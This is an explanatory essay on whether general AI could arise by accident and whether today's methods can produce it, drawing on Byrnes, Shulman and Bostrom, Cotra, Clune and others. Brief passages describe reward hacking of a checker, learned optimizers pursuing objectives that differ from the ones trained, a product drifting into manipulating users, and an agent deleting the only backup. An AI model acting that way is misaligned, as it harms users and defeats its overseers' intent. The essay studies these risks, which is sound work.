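# Could General AI Arise by Accident, and Are Today's Methods Able to Produce It at All?

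## What is being asked, and the methods in question

General AI (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) is a system that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can do, including unfamiliar ones. Several large companies are openly trying to build one. An older worry is accidental emergence, in which AGI appears without anyone meaning to build it, or in a system whose makers expected something far more limited. People who think this worry is overblown tend to give one of two replies.

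The tool-dependence claim is that the chance of such an accident depends on the method. Some ways of building AI could produce a general intelligence that nobody designed, while others would produce one only if somebody first worked out how to make it. Brin, in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, also says that the method matters, though Brin is writing about the character of the resulting minds and not about accidents. Laboratories are exploring about half a dozen general routes to AI, Brin writes, and the minds they produce might differ, for instance, in how hard it would be to give them human ethical values.

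The unsuitability claim goes further. It is that today's methods cannot produce general AI at all, whether anyone intends it or not.

If the unsuitability claim is true, today's methods cannot produce general AI by accident, because they cannot produce it at all. But showing that language models cannot produce it would not tell us whether evolutionary search could, or whatever replaces language models in ten years. If any of these other methods could produce general AI by accident, the unsuitability claim would make the tool-dependence claim true, because methods would then differ in whether they can produce it by accident.

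Suppose instead that the unsuitability claim is false. Today's methods might then produce general AI by accident, or they might produce it only after years of deliberate effort, in which case accidents would still be a minor worry. So refuting the unsuitability claim does not show that accidents are likely. The two claims also need different evidence. One undisputed general AI built with today's methods would refute the unsuitability claim, but no single system could settle the tool-dependence claim, because it compares methods.

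### What "accident" can mean

People use the word for at least four things.

A product built for some other purpose might turn out to be general if its job rewards breadth. *AI origin question* (hairyfigment, 2015), a post on the forum LessWrong, listed candidates: an improved Siri, a program that writes advertisements or spam people will click on, one that plays the stock market, one that makes viral music videos, an artificial programmer, and a program that sifts data for threats to national security. One commenter thought the stock-market program was the most likely, because valuing a nanotechnology company would require judging whether its plans are realistic, while an advertising program only has to produce a story that interests people. Another commenter replied that anyone who knew enough to make such a product general by mistake would know enough to do it on purpose. hairyfigment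 asked in response whether someone wouldn't have used that knowledge to make money before it was clearly enough for AGI.

A laboratory might also be seeking general AI and get it sooner, or in a stronger form, than it planned. Expectations in this field are unsteady. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked, compares surveys of AI researchers from 2022 and 2023. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in the first survey to 2047 in the second. On the forecasting site Metaculus, which sets a lower bar, the median went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. These are only changes of opinion, but researchers whose median estimate can move thirteen years in a single year could easily misjudge a particular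 training run.

Intelligence might also form in a network whose parts have designers but which nobody designed as a whole. A 2019 report from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, describes general intelligence as something many separate AI services, including services that develop new ones, could supply together without a single agent at the centre. People still set the goals in that account, but not in the accidental version. The nearest thing to a public scare about this came in January 2026 with Moltbook, a social network populated by more than a million AI agents. Moltbook is poor evidence of accidental intelligence because, as Sarma and colleagues recount, security researchers soon found exposed databases and activity that people were largely directing.

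The last sense of "accident" is unintended harm done by a system built on purpose, such as when an agent asked to free up disk space deletes the only backup. Safety researchers often mean this by "AI accidents". It is easy to confuse with accidental emergence, but it concerns what a system does, not how it became general. Even a quite narrow system can cause this kind of harm, so it could happen even if both claims were true. This report is only about the by-product, the early arrival and the undesigned network.

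### What counts as general

The term "AGI" has never had one meaning. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who emphasized power and usefulness. He used it for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and are usable almost anywhere human intelligence would otherwise be needed. Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined the term again in 2001 as the title of a book by Ben Goertzel. Goertzel emphasized learning, and the term in his book meant systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding that can learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were created.

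"Strong AI" is another name for general AI, and both claims use it that way. The philosopher John Searle instead used the phrase for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer has a mind. Neither claim depends on whether a system has a mind in Searle's sense, because it could do every task in an office with or without one.

The definition of general AI can decide the answer before anyone looks at evidence. Musser interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google in September 2026 for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the early language models were general despite being barely articulate, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things that nobody had trained them for. By this definition, the claim that today's methods are unsuited to producing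 general AI has been false for years. General AI has arguably also arisen by accident, since the models were trained only to predict the next word.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI more strictly, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that the company thinks its model GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, likely marks the onset of AGI. If so, the claim that today's methods are unsuited to producing AGI is false under this definition too, though AGI would not have arisen by accident, since the company was aiming for it. The announcement is weaker evidence than it sounds. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both declared that AGI had arrived without tying the statement to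 a definition or a test.

The question remains open under other definitions. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, measured with tests adapted from human psychology. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57%; storing long-term memories was among the weakest areas. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to train on the entire internet. Under that standard, the claim that today's methods are unsuitable is nearly true by definition, because training on enormous data sets is part of those methods.

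If the question is whether a method can produce general AI, the definition of general AI should not mention the method. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind list ten faculties, including learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and compare a system with a sample of adults on each. They look at what the system accomplishes, not how it does so. They also expect that a system with a serious weakness in any one faculty will fail at some real tasks that most people can do. Defining general AI by tasks, including unfamiliar ones, also keeps the method out of the definition, but it leaves "most" vague, so it will not settle some disputes.

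Even with a fixed definition, someone has to decide what counts as part of the system. Burnell and colleagues include built-in tools, though they admit that this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. The choice can change a system's score substantially. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI agent can work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments. According to the AGI Society, the same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on it with the testers' standard connecting software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

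Experts' forecasts depend on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. An occupation is presumably a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by the phrasing. Wording also mattered in the dispute that followed a research team's 2023 claim to have seen "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that the two sides largely agreed about what the model did and disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

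### The families of methods

In the oldest approach, a programmer writes the rules. A noughts-and-crosses program might have rules to take the third square if it has two in a row and that square is free, and otherwise to block if its opponent has two in a row. Although people write every rule, such programs can surprise their programmers, and a hand-written chess program can beat its programmer.

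In search-based methods, an automatic process rather than a programmer finds the program that does the work, so the tool-dependence claim applies most clearly to these methods.

Evolutionary search starts with a population of random candidates, scores each one, discards the worst, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats the process for many generations. To get a simulated creature that moves, the programmer only has to write the copying procedure and a score, such as the distance the creature covers in ten seconds. The search may produce a creature with legs, which the programmer never specified, or one with a tall body that covers the distance by falling over. The programmer may not know how the winning creature works.

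Gradient descent searches in a more directed way. It works on a neural network, which is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The smallest possible network has a single weight, w, that multiplies its input. If the input is 2, the right answer is 6, and w starts at 1, the output is 2. The error, measured as the square of the miss, is (2 − 6)² = 16. Calculus gives the slope of that error with respect to w as 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, and the minus sign means that raising w will lower the error. Moving w against the slope by a tenth of the slope's size takes it from 1 to 2.6, which raises the output to 5.2 and cuts the error to 0.64. The next step takes w to 2.92, and further steps bring it closer to 3. Large models have billions of weights or more, and the same calculation gives the useful direction for all of them at once. Evolutionary search has to find good changes by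 trial, which is far too slow to be practical at that size.

Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, stresses in *AI is found, not designed* what the two kinds of search share. Developers find the finished weights by small steps rather than writing them, and continue until every further step would make performance worse. With the largest models, they usually stop sooner, when the budget runs out. The comparison is fair for the weights, but people still choose the layout of the network, the data and the measure of error, so a trained model is partly designed.

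A large language model, or LLM, is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of text, a stage called pretraining. The network assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and the error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. For example, if the text is "17 + 25 =" and the continuation is "42", the error is about 4.6 if the network gave "42" a one per cent chance, and about 0.1 if it gave it ninety per cent. Gradient descent reduces the error, which can happen because the network stores this particular sum or because it learns to add, and nobody specifies which.

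Reinforcement learning rewards a model for outcomes instead of giving it examples to copy. A developer gives the model a mathematics problem with a known answer, has it write sixteen solutions, and adjusts the weights, again by gradient descent, so that the steps in the correct solutions become more likely and the steps in the wrong ones less likely. Nobody shows the model a solution. The reward strengthens whatever the checker accepts, whether that is an unusual method that works or a trick that fools the checker.

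Chain of thought and tool use change how a model runs without necessarily changing its weights. With chain of thought, a model can multiply 23 by 47 by writing 23 × 40 = 920, then 23 × 7 = 161, then the total, 1,081, with each line serving as input for the next. With tool use, it can send the multiplication to a calculator program and read back the result, and it can run code or search the web in the same way. The families of methods overlap in practice, since developers now use reinforcement learning to improve both written reasoning and tool use.

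"Today's methods" means the combination of large neural networks, training by gradient descent on huge data sets, further training by reinforcement learning, and the use of written-out reasoning and software tools when the model runs. Hand-written rules remain mostly in the code that connects a model to its tools. People disagree about whether a language model with all these additions is still the method that earlier critics dismissed.

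## The view that general AI will not arise by accident

The simplest argument against accidents is that general AI is too hard to build by accident. Manfred, a commenter in hairyfigment's 2015 thread, drew on this argument in replying that anyone who knew enough to build it by accident would know enough to build it on purpose. Manfred expected universities, governments in an arms race, or something in between to build general AI deliberately, because most research does not wait for a profitable product.

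hairyfigment, who expected profitable products to come first, doubted that universities would begin a credible AGI project before one of those products was well under way. The people then trying to build AGI "seem like kooks", hairyfigment wrote, and had little support from respectable institutions. Manfred has done better on that point, since the leading developers now name AGI as their goal. But they are companies, not universities or governments, and on the way there they sell assistants and programming tools, both of which were on hairyfigment's list.

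hairyfigment also gave a reason why the makers of such a product might not notice what they had. A program that maximizes clicks or trading profit does better if it can influence people, so growing skill at manipulation would just look like the product working.

The last candidate on the list was uploads, which are copies of human brains running as software. Another commenter thought these might come first if computers became extremely powerful before anyone could define intelligence. Copying a brain would be deliberate, but the people who did it might not understand how the copy thinks. In his reply, Manfred assumes that whoever makes a general AI, even by mistake, must know how. But human brains evolved without anyone knowing how to make them. If an automatic search could do the same inside a computer, its owners would not need to know how either.

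### The analogy with evolution

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and neuroscience, argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021) that training will not produce AGI the way natural selection produced human intelligence. He accepts that the two processes are similar in one respect. When developers train a program to play Pac-Man, an outer algorithm (the training procedure) repeatedly edits an inner algorithm (the trained model, which takes the screen as input and outputs moves). Natural selection likewise edited the human brain's algorithm through the genome.

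Byrnes splits that conclusion into three ingredients:

- "Outer + inner": people write and run an automatic search, which finds the inner algorithm.
- "Outer as lead designer": the search does the real design work. Its owners might not even know, for instance, that the program it found plans by looking ahead through a tree of possible moves.
- "Inner as AGI": the inner algorithm is intelligent by itself, with the search switched off. A person can answer a hard question without first waiting for a few generations of descendants.

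He thinks AGI could well have two of these, but not all three. Without the lead designer, the search only tunes a few settings, such as the number of layers, in a program that people designed. Without "inner as AGI", the learning procedure keeps running while the system is in use, much as people keep learning all their lives.

The post is about how people will build AGI and hardly mentions accidents, but its discussion of the lead designer is relevant to them. If search cannot be the lead designer, general AI has to wait until somebody works out a suitable learning algorithm, probably after looking for one.

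Byrnes prefers a different analogy, "genome = code". The human genome corresponds to the code that engineers write for building and training a model, a lifetime of learning corresponds to the training, and an adult corresponds to the trained model. The engineers take the place of evolution. A later version, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (Byrnes, 2025), gives evolution a small role, since researchers may use an automatic search to set a handful of adjustable numbers whose purpose they understand.

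### Is search a bad way to design a learner?

Byrnes first appeals to history. Engineers who wanted flapping machines studied birds and aerodynamics, then built and tested machines, rather than breeding them over many generations in a simulator. A commenter replied that machine learning is the exception among engineering fields, because it already depends on enormous automatic searches, and the models found this way have improved hugely with little change to the search procedure. Byrnes largely conceded this, saying "Outside views only go so far".

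His next reason is better. He argues that automatic design works best for algorithms that are extremely complicated but need little computation to run, such as image classifiers. No programmer could write down what trucks look like in all their shapes and colours, and a classifier runs thousands of times a second, so a search can test it again and again. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may run for weeks on a supercomputer, and it rests on a few general principles that people can think of themselves, such as that things seen once will probably turn up again.

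One critic who had read a draft doubted that the design is so simple. The human brain has hundreds of distinct regions, and AI researchers have increasingly left that sort of internal structure to training instead of designing it themselves. Byrnes guessed that specifying the regions and their connections takes hundreds or perhaps a few thousand bits, and that people could supply much of this information by reading about neuroanatomy or by trial and error.

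He also wrote that people had invented every learning algorithm anyone had heard of, and that automatic search had found none. This was too strong even in 2021. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) had already described a search that found a complete rule for updating a reinforcement learner. Such learners usually rely on a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from the present situation. The search found something else for the learner to predict, and a way to learn from those predictions. It ran in toy environments, but the rule it found also worked on Atari video games.

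A commenter pointed Byrnes to a similar result from 2021, in which a search had arrived at a well-known learning method that people had invented decades earlier. Byrnes calculated that the part the search had found held at most 104 bits, the equivalent of 104 yes-or-no choices, and that the human-written code around it would probably run to thousands of lines. The researchers had also made sure in advance that the known method was among the options. This is a fair answer to that example, but it fits Oh and colleagues less well, because their search replaced one of the field's basic concepts. Byrnes also wrote that, for all he knew, AGI might be just a few more such searches away, though he doubted it.

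Newer work indicates how much training it takes to search for a learning rule. *GREMLIN* (2026) follows the procedure of an earlier system, DiscoRL, whose best reported rule took about 600 million steps of play on each of 57 Atari games, or roughly 34.2 billion steps in all. GREMLIN trained on 224.8 million steps. Each of its 32 parallel learners trained for between 100,000 and a million steps before a fresh one replaced it, compared with 20 to 200 million steps for DiscoRL's learners. The researchers shortened each learner's training mainly to save money. Search can therefore find learning rules, at least when each learner only has to master a simple game, but a learner that had to acquire common sense would need to train for much longer.

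### Where the knowledge comes from

Byrnes expects an AGI to be able to learn a subject that is new to it, building concepts on top of concepts as far as the subject requires. He goes through five ways a system might gain this ability.

| Arrangement | Byrnes's assessment |
|---|---|
| The learning procedure keeps running while the system is in use | Likely, with people writing the procedure |
| A search finds a learner that starts with no knowledge, lets it learn for a whole "lifetime", edits it and restarts it from nothing | How the human brain evolved, but far too slow for engineers |
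| A search edits the learner but carries its knowledge over from one version to the next | Workable only if people design the store of knowledge |
| People build the starting knowledge, and the learner extends it | People have again designed much of the system |
| A search produces both the starting knowledge and the ability to extend it | Unlikely, but the best chance for the evolution analogy |

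Restarting from scratch is slow because each lifetime must be long enough for the AI to acquire common sense. Byrnes thinks that would take at least weeks or months, and possibly more than a year. Programmers would use ordinary engineering, studying each result, forming a theory about what went wrong and changing the code themselves, rather than wait decades for a search that makes one small edit at a time.

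A commenter asked why a simulated evolution could not save time by copying chunks of a learned brain into the offspring. Byrnes answered that if the learning machinery and the learned content are mixed together, they are hard to tell apart, and a search might edit the content when it should be improving the machinery. He admitted that it was hard to know how serious this problem would be.

The last arrangement matters most for today's methods because GPT-3, the large language model of 2020, already had part of it. Training had filled it with knowledge, and it could work some things out from the text in its prompt. Byrnes saw two obstacles to going further. The first is that the more a model already knows, the less pressure there is on it to learn. If the training task is to read a biology textbook and pass a quiz, for example, a model can pass by learning from the book or by already knowing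 the biology. Evolution avoided this problem because the genome, at less than a gigabyte, has little room for knowledge. The second is that the central problem of AGI would need solving twice. Gradient descent already builds an understanding of the world in the model's weights, and the trained model would have to do the same by a quite different process, with its weights fixed. Byrnes expected developers to skip the second solution and keep gradient descent running.

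Byrnes called this the weakest link in this part of the case, and later added a caveat to the post that GPT-3 is in a sense a learning algorithm produced by automatic search, since its earlier layers pick things up from the prompt and its later layers use them. He does not count it because he thinks this kind of learning alone is not enough for AGI. Commenters were not persuaded. One argued that a model that can read a thousand-word article and then answer questions about it has learned something, and that leaving it out comes close to defining a learning algorithm as one that people understand. This seems right, since nobody wrote the procedure that does this in-context learning, whatever its limits. The same commenter accepted that progress on searching for learners had been weak, but took this to mean that the approach might need something like 10³³ operations instead of 10²⁸. That is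 a hundred thousand times more, but still far from impossible.

By 2026 the disagreement had narrowed to whether a model with fixed weights can go on learning indefinitely. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes imagines training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts that the model could not build on the textbooks, however many notes it wrote to itself, because it would understand the notes no better than the textbooks. A commenter replied that a good note could pass on what the model had just understood, and that reinforcement learning could train it to write notes it can use, but nobody had run the experiment.

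If the commenter is right, open-ended learning could arise by accident, as a side effect of training models on longer and longer tasks. On Byrnes's view, somebody will have to write it deliberately, and people are already trying. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of evidence that continual learning is easier than it seems, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

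### The cost of running a black box

Byrnes's remaining argument is that a general AI found by search might, he thinks, run orders of magnitude slower than one whose designers understood it. Sorting a list and analysing a sound wave usually involve quite different operations on a chip, because programmers write a different program for each task and other software fits each program to the hardware. Two neural networks with the same layout carry out almost identical operations, mostly multiplying grids of numbers, whatever they have learned to do. So if a learner needs a working memory and the programmers did not know that, the search has to build one out of multiplications, even though the chip already has a memory that a programmer could have used directly. A team that designed its learner would therefore have a large advantage over a team that searched for one.

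A commenter expected the penalty to be far less than tenfold for almost any useful algorithm, if people choose a network layout that suits the chips. Neither the commenter nor Byrnes had measurements. Tool use has probably weakened Byrnes's argument since then, because a model that can write and run a program does not have to sort a list by multiplying grids of numbers. The penalty also only affects which of two teams builds general AI first. A slow, expensive general AI that nobody meant to build would still be an accident, and it could come first if the team that wants to design a learner has not yet worked out how.

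### Could the internet wake up?

In the best-known story of accidental AI, intelligence emerges from the internet as a whole, without a training run. Scientific American's *Is AI Dangerous?*, a blog post from about 2015, suggests this might happen if intelligence is something that the right kind of very complex system produces. The internet then had about 15 billion active connections and was forecast to have 50 billion by 2020. The blogger's better point is that more and more of the internet consisted of algorithms built to find patterns, which exchanged data with one another and with billions of people. But the blogger also acknowledges that hoping for intelligence from complexity alone is like throwing spare parts into a box and expecting a bicycle, and that nobody knows what the right conditions would be.

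In the cases we know about, intelligence came from repeated variation and selection, not from size and complexity. According to Byrnes's 2025 essay, evolution and science both generate variations, select the ones that work, and keep building on them. The internet also generates endless variation, and it has plenty of local selection. Routing software favours quick routes, and advertising software favours whatever people click on. But no process tests the internet as a whole for how well it thinks, discards the versions that think badly and copies the rest. Without such a process, there is no reason to expect billions of parts, each adjusted for its own small job, to form a mind.

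People do this selecting when they keep the software and ideas that work well together, but then much of the intelligence is theirs. In the 2015 thread, someone suggested that linking brains directly might create a "meta-consciousness" found in neither brain. Others replied that people already have brain-to-brain communication, called language, and that the meta-consciousness is called culture. A network of capable AI agents might develop something similar, more plausibly than a network of thermostats and phones could. But the agents would have to be capable already, so the network would not explain where their intelligence came from.

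### What the designer does not foresee

Even if Byrnes is right that people will write the learning algorithm, they may not know what they have written. He cites GPT-3 as evidence that a simple algorithm that people understand, with a very simple objective, can learn a common-sense model of the world. This supports his view that people can do the designing, but it also makes it easier to imagine someone accidentally writing an algorithm that is enough for general AI before anyone knows that it is enough. hairyfigment asked Manfred about this gap between having the knowledge and being able to tell that it is "sufficient to create AGI".

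People also disagree about how large the surprise could be. Some expect training to create an inner process that improves far faster than training could improve it, as human civilization outran biological evolution. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (Pope, 2023) replies that evolution's leap happened for reasons specific to evolution. As Byrnes recounts the argument, humans advanced far beyond other animals because they could pass on far more ideas, and language models already absorb ideas in bulk, so they will not make a similar jump. Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor guide to AI training, but he thinks humans not only pass on ideas but also judge which ones make sense and build on those. He expects a future algorithm to do all of this in every field. He allows that it might arrive in a single training run that leaves its predecessors far behind, though he would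 bet on something more gradual. A laboratory that had such a run would have been trying to build AGI, but would have got it sooner than it planned.

Byrnes illustrates the limits of design with a story about a demigod, Ev, who designs human beings 100,000 years ago. To help them survive and reproduce, she gives them a powerful learning algorithm and innate drives, such as a liking for sweet food and an aversion to pain. She tests the design in Africa, where it works well, then leaves and returns in 2025. She finds contraceptives, ice cream and people exploring imaginary landscapes in video games. Ev intended every part of the design but could have foreseen hardly any of this, because her creatures kept learning and changing the world they learned from.

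Human programmers would not go away for 100,000 years, and they can test a system before release and watch it afterwards. Byrnes accepts that supervision could make a large difference. He has less faith in testing, because a system that can keep working out new things will end up in situations that no test covered.

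## The view that some methods can produce general AI nobody designed

Supporters of the tool-dependence claim point out that people can build a machine without understanding how it will work. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) expected this. He guessed that a program able to pass for a person in conversation would need about a billion binary digits of storage. Sixty people working at his own rate of a thousand digits a day would take about fifty years to write that much, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He proposed instead writing a much simpler program, which he called a child machine, and teaching it. He wrote that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though able to predict some of its behaviour.

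Turing compared this procedure to evolution. An experimenter would build a child machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. The changes would correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped this would be quicker than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a fix. Success would not be an accident, since the teacher is trying to make a mind. But an accident is still possible, because a teacher who does not know what is going on inside a machine may not know everything it can do.

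### The example of evolution

Natural selection had no aim, but it produced general intelligence in one line of apes because intelligence helped them leave descendants. In *AI-GAs* (2019), the computer scientist Jeff Clune calls this an "existence proof" that a simple, unintelligent algorithm can produce general intelligence.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two arguments that start from this fact. The first is that if a blind process solved the problem, clever engineers probably can too. That may be right, but it is about engineers succeeding on purpose. The second is that a similar search, run on a fast enough computer, would produce similar results. The tool-dependence claim needs something like the second argument, which also assumes that computers can do a comparable amount of searching and that evolution on Earth did not depend on extraordinary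 luck.

### What makes a method capable of surprise

Nobody worries that a payroll program will turn out to be generally intelligent. Such a program differs from evolution in at least four relevant ways.

The most basic factor in whether a method can produce general AI is the range of programs it can reach. No amount of searching will find a general intelligence outside that range. The variety of the training tasks also matters, because a search keeps whatever scores well. A special trick will usually do well on a single task, but tricks stop working if the tasks keep changing. The less the designer specifies, the more the search has to supply, and it may supply something the designer never thought of. Finally, the amount of computing limits how far the search can get.

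| Method | Programs it can reach | Variety of tasks | What people specify | Computing spent on the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | Only the one somebody wrote | Whatever the programmer had in mind | Every rule | None |
| Narrow image classifier | Ways of matching pictures to a fixed list of labels | One task | The labels, the examples, the network's layout | Modest |
| Large language model | A very wide range, especially if the model can write and run code | Most of what people write about, plus the tasks developers reward | The layout, the data, the rewards | Nearly 10²⁷ operations in one 2026 run |
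| Open-ended evolution | Potentially any program, including new ways of learning | Grows as the search goes on | Copying, variation and the starting conditions | Potentially far more than any laboratory can afford |

Open-ended evolution is an evolutionary search that keeps producing new challenges as well as new candidates, as happened on Earth, where species are part of one another's environment. With enough funding, it ranks first on every feature, followed by language models, classifiers and hand-written rules. But developers have spent their largest budgets on language models, and a method that could in principle produce almost anything will produce little on a small budget. Language models may therefore be the likelier source of surprises for now.

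The ranking also helps explain why many AI researchers used to find the idea silly. In a 2012 online discussion of such researchers' views on risk, one participant suggested that they might be picturing only more refined versions of the machine-learning systems of the day. Those systems could search only a narrow space of programs, fixed in advance by their structure, so it would have been silly to expect one of them to start improving itself. That reasoning was sound for an image classifier, but it does not apply to a language model, which can write programs, including programs that train other models.

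### The cost of repeating evolution

Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computing it would take to copy what evolution did. They start with the first nervous systems, since engineers who have electricity do not need to reinvent the chemistry of cells. There are about 10¹⁹ insects in the world. If each has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, that makes 10²⁴ neurons, which they multiply by ten to cover all other animals, giving 10²⁵. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second of simulated time, so simulating every nervous system on Earth would take 10²⁸ operations a second. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take a billion times as many, or 10³⁷ operations a second.

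More detailed models of neurons raise the figure and cruder ones lower it. They published a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations a second, sustained for a year, although the crudest model they describe would give about 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10¹⁶, and they calculated that even another century of steady improvement in computer chips would not close the gap.

The researcher Ajeya Cotra made a lower estimate in a 2020 draft report that tried to forecast when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to the research group Epoch AI, she assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any one time since the first neurons, each doing as much computing as a nematode worm. This gave a median of about 10⁴¹ operations in total. She gave only a 10% weight to the possibility that training such an AI would take that many operations, and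 also considered several that required fewer.

For comparison, Bhatia (2026) estimates in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷ operations. That is probably the largest training run with a public estimate.

| What the training has to match | Total operations | Multiple of GPT-6 Astra's training |
|---|---|---|
| All nervous systems for a billion years (Shulman and Bostrom, simple neurons) | about 3 × 10⁴⁴ | 300,000 trillion |
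| All ancestors since the first neurons (Cotra) | about 10⁴¹ | 100 trillion |
| A search like evolution's, but guided by gradients, for a model with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes (Cotra) | about 10³³ | 1 million |
| One human brain growing up, to the age of 32 (Cotra) | about 10²⁸ | 10 |

Epoch AI also found that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a 100-trillion-fold increase would take about twenty years. But the growth has come partly from bigger budgets, which can't keep growing that fast for two decades. So nobody will repeat evolution by brute force any time soon, and certainly not by accident.

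However, a search run by people could be far more efficient than evolution. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, evolution was not selecting for intelligence most of the time. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so a cleverer animal often left fewer descendants, and much of the selection was driven by other pressures, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Engineers could avoid all this waste, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether that would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵. A factor of 10¹⁰ would lower Cotra's figure for evolution to 10³¹ operations, ten thousand times as many as were used to train GPT-6 Astra.

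None of the totals for evolution includes the computation needed to simulate bodies and a world for them to live in, which nature already provided. Simulating nature down to its physics would be hopeless, but Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment that tests reasoning directly would probably work better anyway.

### Would evolution succeed a second time?

Even a perfect simulation of Earth's history might not produce intelligence, because evolution may have been lucky. We cannot find out whether it was just by noting that intelligence evolved here. Every civilization will find that evolution produced its ancestors, whether intelligence evolves on nearly every planet that has life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because the planets where it never evolved have no one to observe that. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

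How much it weakens the argument depends on how people should reason about their own existence, and Shulman and Bostrom compare two approaches. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all observers of your kind. If that group consists of all evolved intelligent beings, every member lives on a planet where evolution produced intelligence, whether that is common or rare, so our own existence is not evidence for either.

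The other approach adds the Self-Indication Assumption, that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers. Suppose there are a million planets with life, and you think it equally likely that intelligence evolves on half of them or on only one. If each civilization has the same number of people, the first hypothesis has 500,000 times as many observers, and you should come to favour it by 500,000 to one. That would largely rescue the evolutionary argument. But by the same reasoning, anyone who thinks there is even a slight chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us should be certain that it does, which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from our existence alone.

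Better evidence comes from animals outside our own line of descent, since the selection effect does not require them to be clever. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows split from our line about 300 million years ago, and one called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull up a bucket of food. So evolution seems able to get from a worm to a fairly clever animal without extraordinary luck.

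Luck may still have played a part both before and after that wormlike ancestor. It already had neurons, which evolved only once, and no other animal has reached human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary record rules out many ways in which intelligence could have been extremely hard to evolve, but not all of them. The existence proof therefore shows that an aimless search can produce general intelligence, but not that one probably would. If Earth was very lucky, a search using 10⁴¹ operations would have only a small chance of success.

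### Searches that find searchers

A search that takes much less computation might produce a general intelligence indirectly, by finding a program that does its own searching. Suppose developers train a network to plan delivery routes. A driver can visit twenty stops in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and the list of customers changes every day, so the network cannot store the answers. It might learn a rule of thumb, such as always going to the nearest stop next. Or it might learn to generate several routes, estimate the length of each and pick the shortest. If this second method lowered the error, gradient descent would strengthen it, even though nobody had written it and perhaps nobody knew it was there.

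Evan Hubinger and colleagues named this possibility mesa-optimization in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They thought it more likely when a model faces varied situations and when training can reach a wide range of algorithms, two of the features in the ranking above. They were mainly concerned that the learned search might optimize for something slightly different from what training rewarded. For example, the delivery network might search for the shortest route when the company wanted the fastest.

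A network that searches for delivery routes is still only a route planner. Learned optimization leads to general AI only if training rewards good searching in many subjects at once, including ones new to the model. But learned optimization shows how a designer could specify a simple search and get a much more capable one inside the model it produces.

Clune wants to do this deliberately. AI researchers usually try to invent the parts of an intelligent machine one by one and then work out how to combine them. Clune calls this the manual approach and thinks there could be hundreds of parts. He instead proposes an "AI-generating algorithm" that would learn as much as possible itself. One part would search for network layouts, another would search for learning algorithms, and a third would keep generating new environments for the resulting AIs to learn in. Clune considers generating environments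 the hardest part, and researchers had hardly begun working on it in 2019.

Clune's main evidence, apart from evolution, is the history of machine learning. Programmers first wrote computer vision systems by hand, which did not work well. Then they designed detectors for edges and textures, and let a learning algorithm decide how to use them. From about 2012 they let a neural network learn the detectors too, which worked better. By 2019 an automatic search had found a network layout that beat every human design on ImageNet, a popular test of image recognition. Clune expects automatic methods to overtake hand design for learning algorithms as well, and thinks this route is somewhat more likely than the manual one to reach general AI first.

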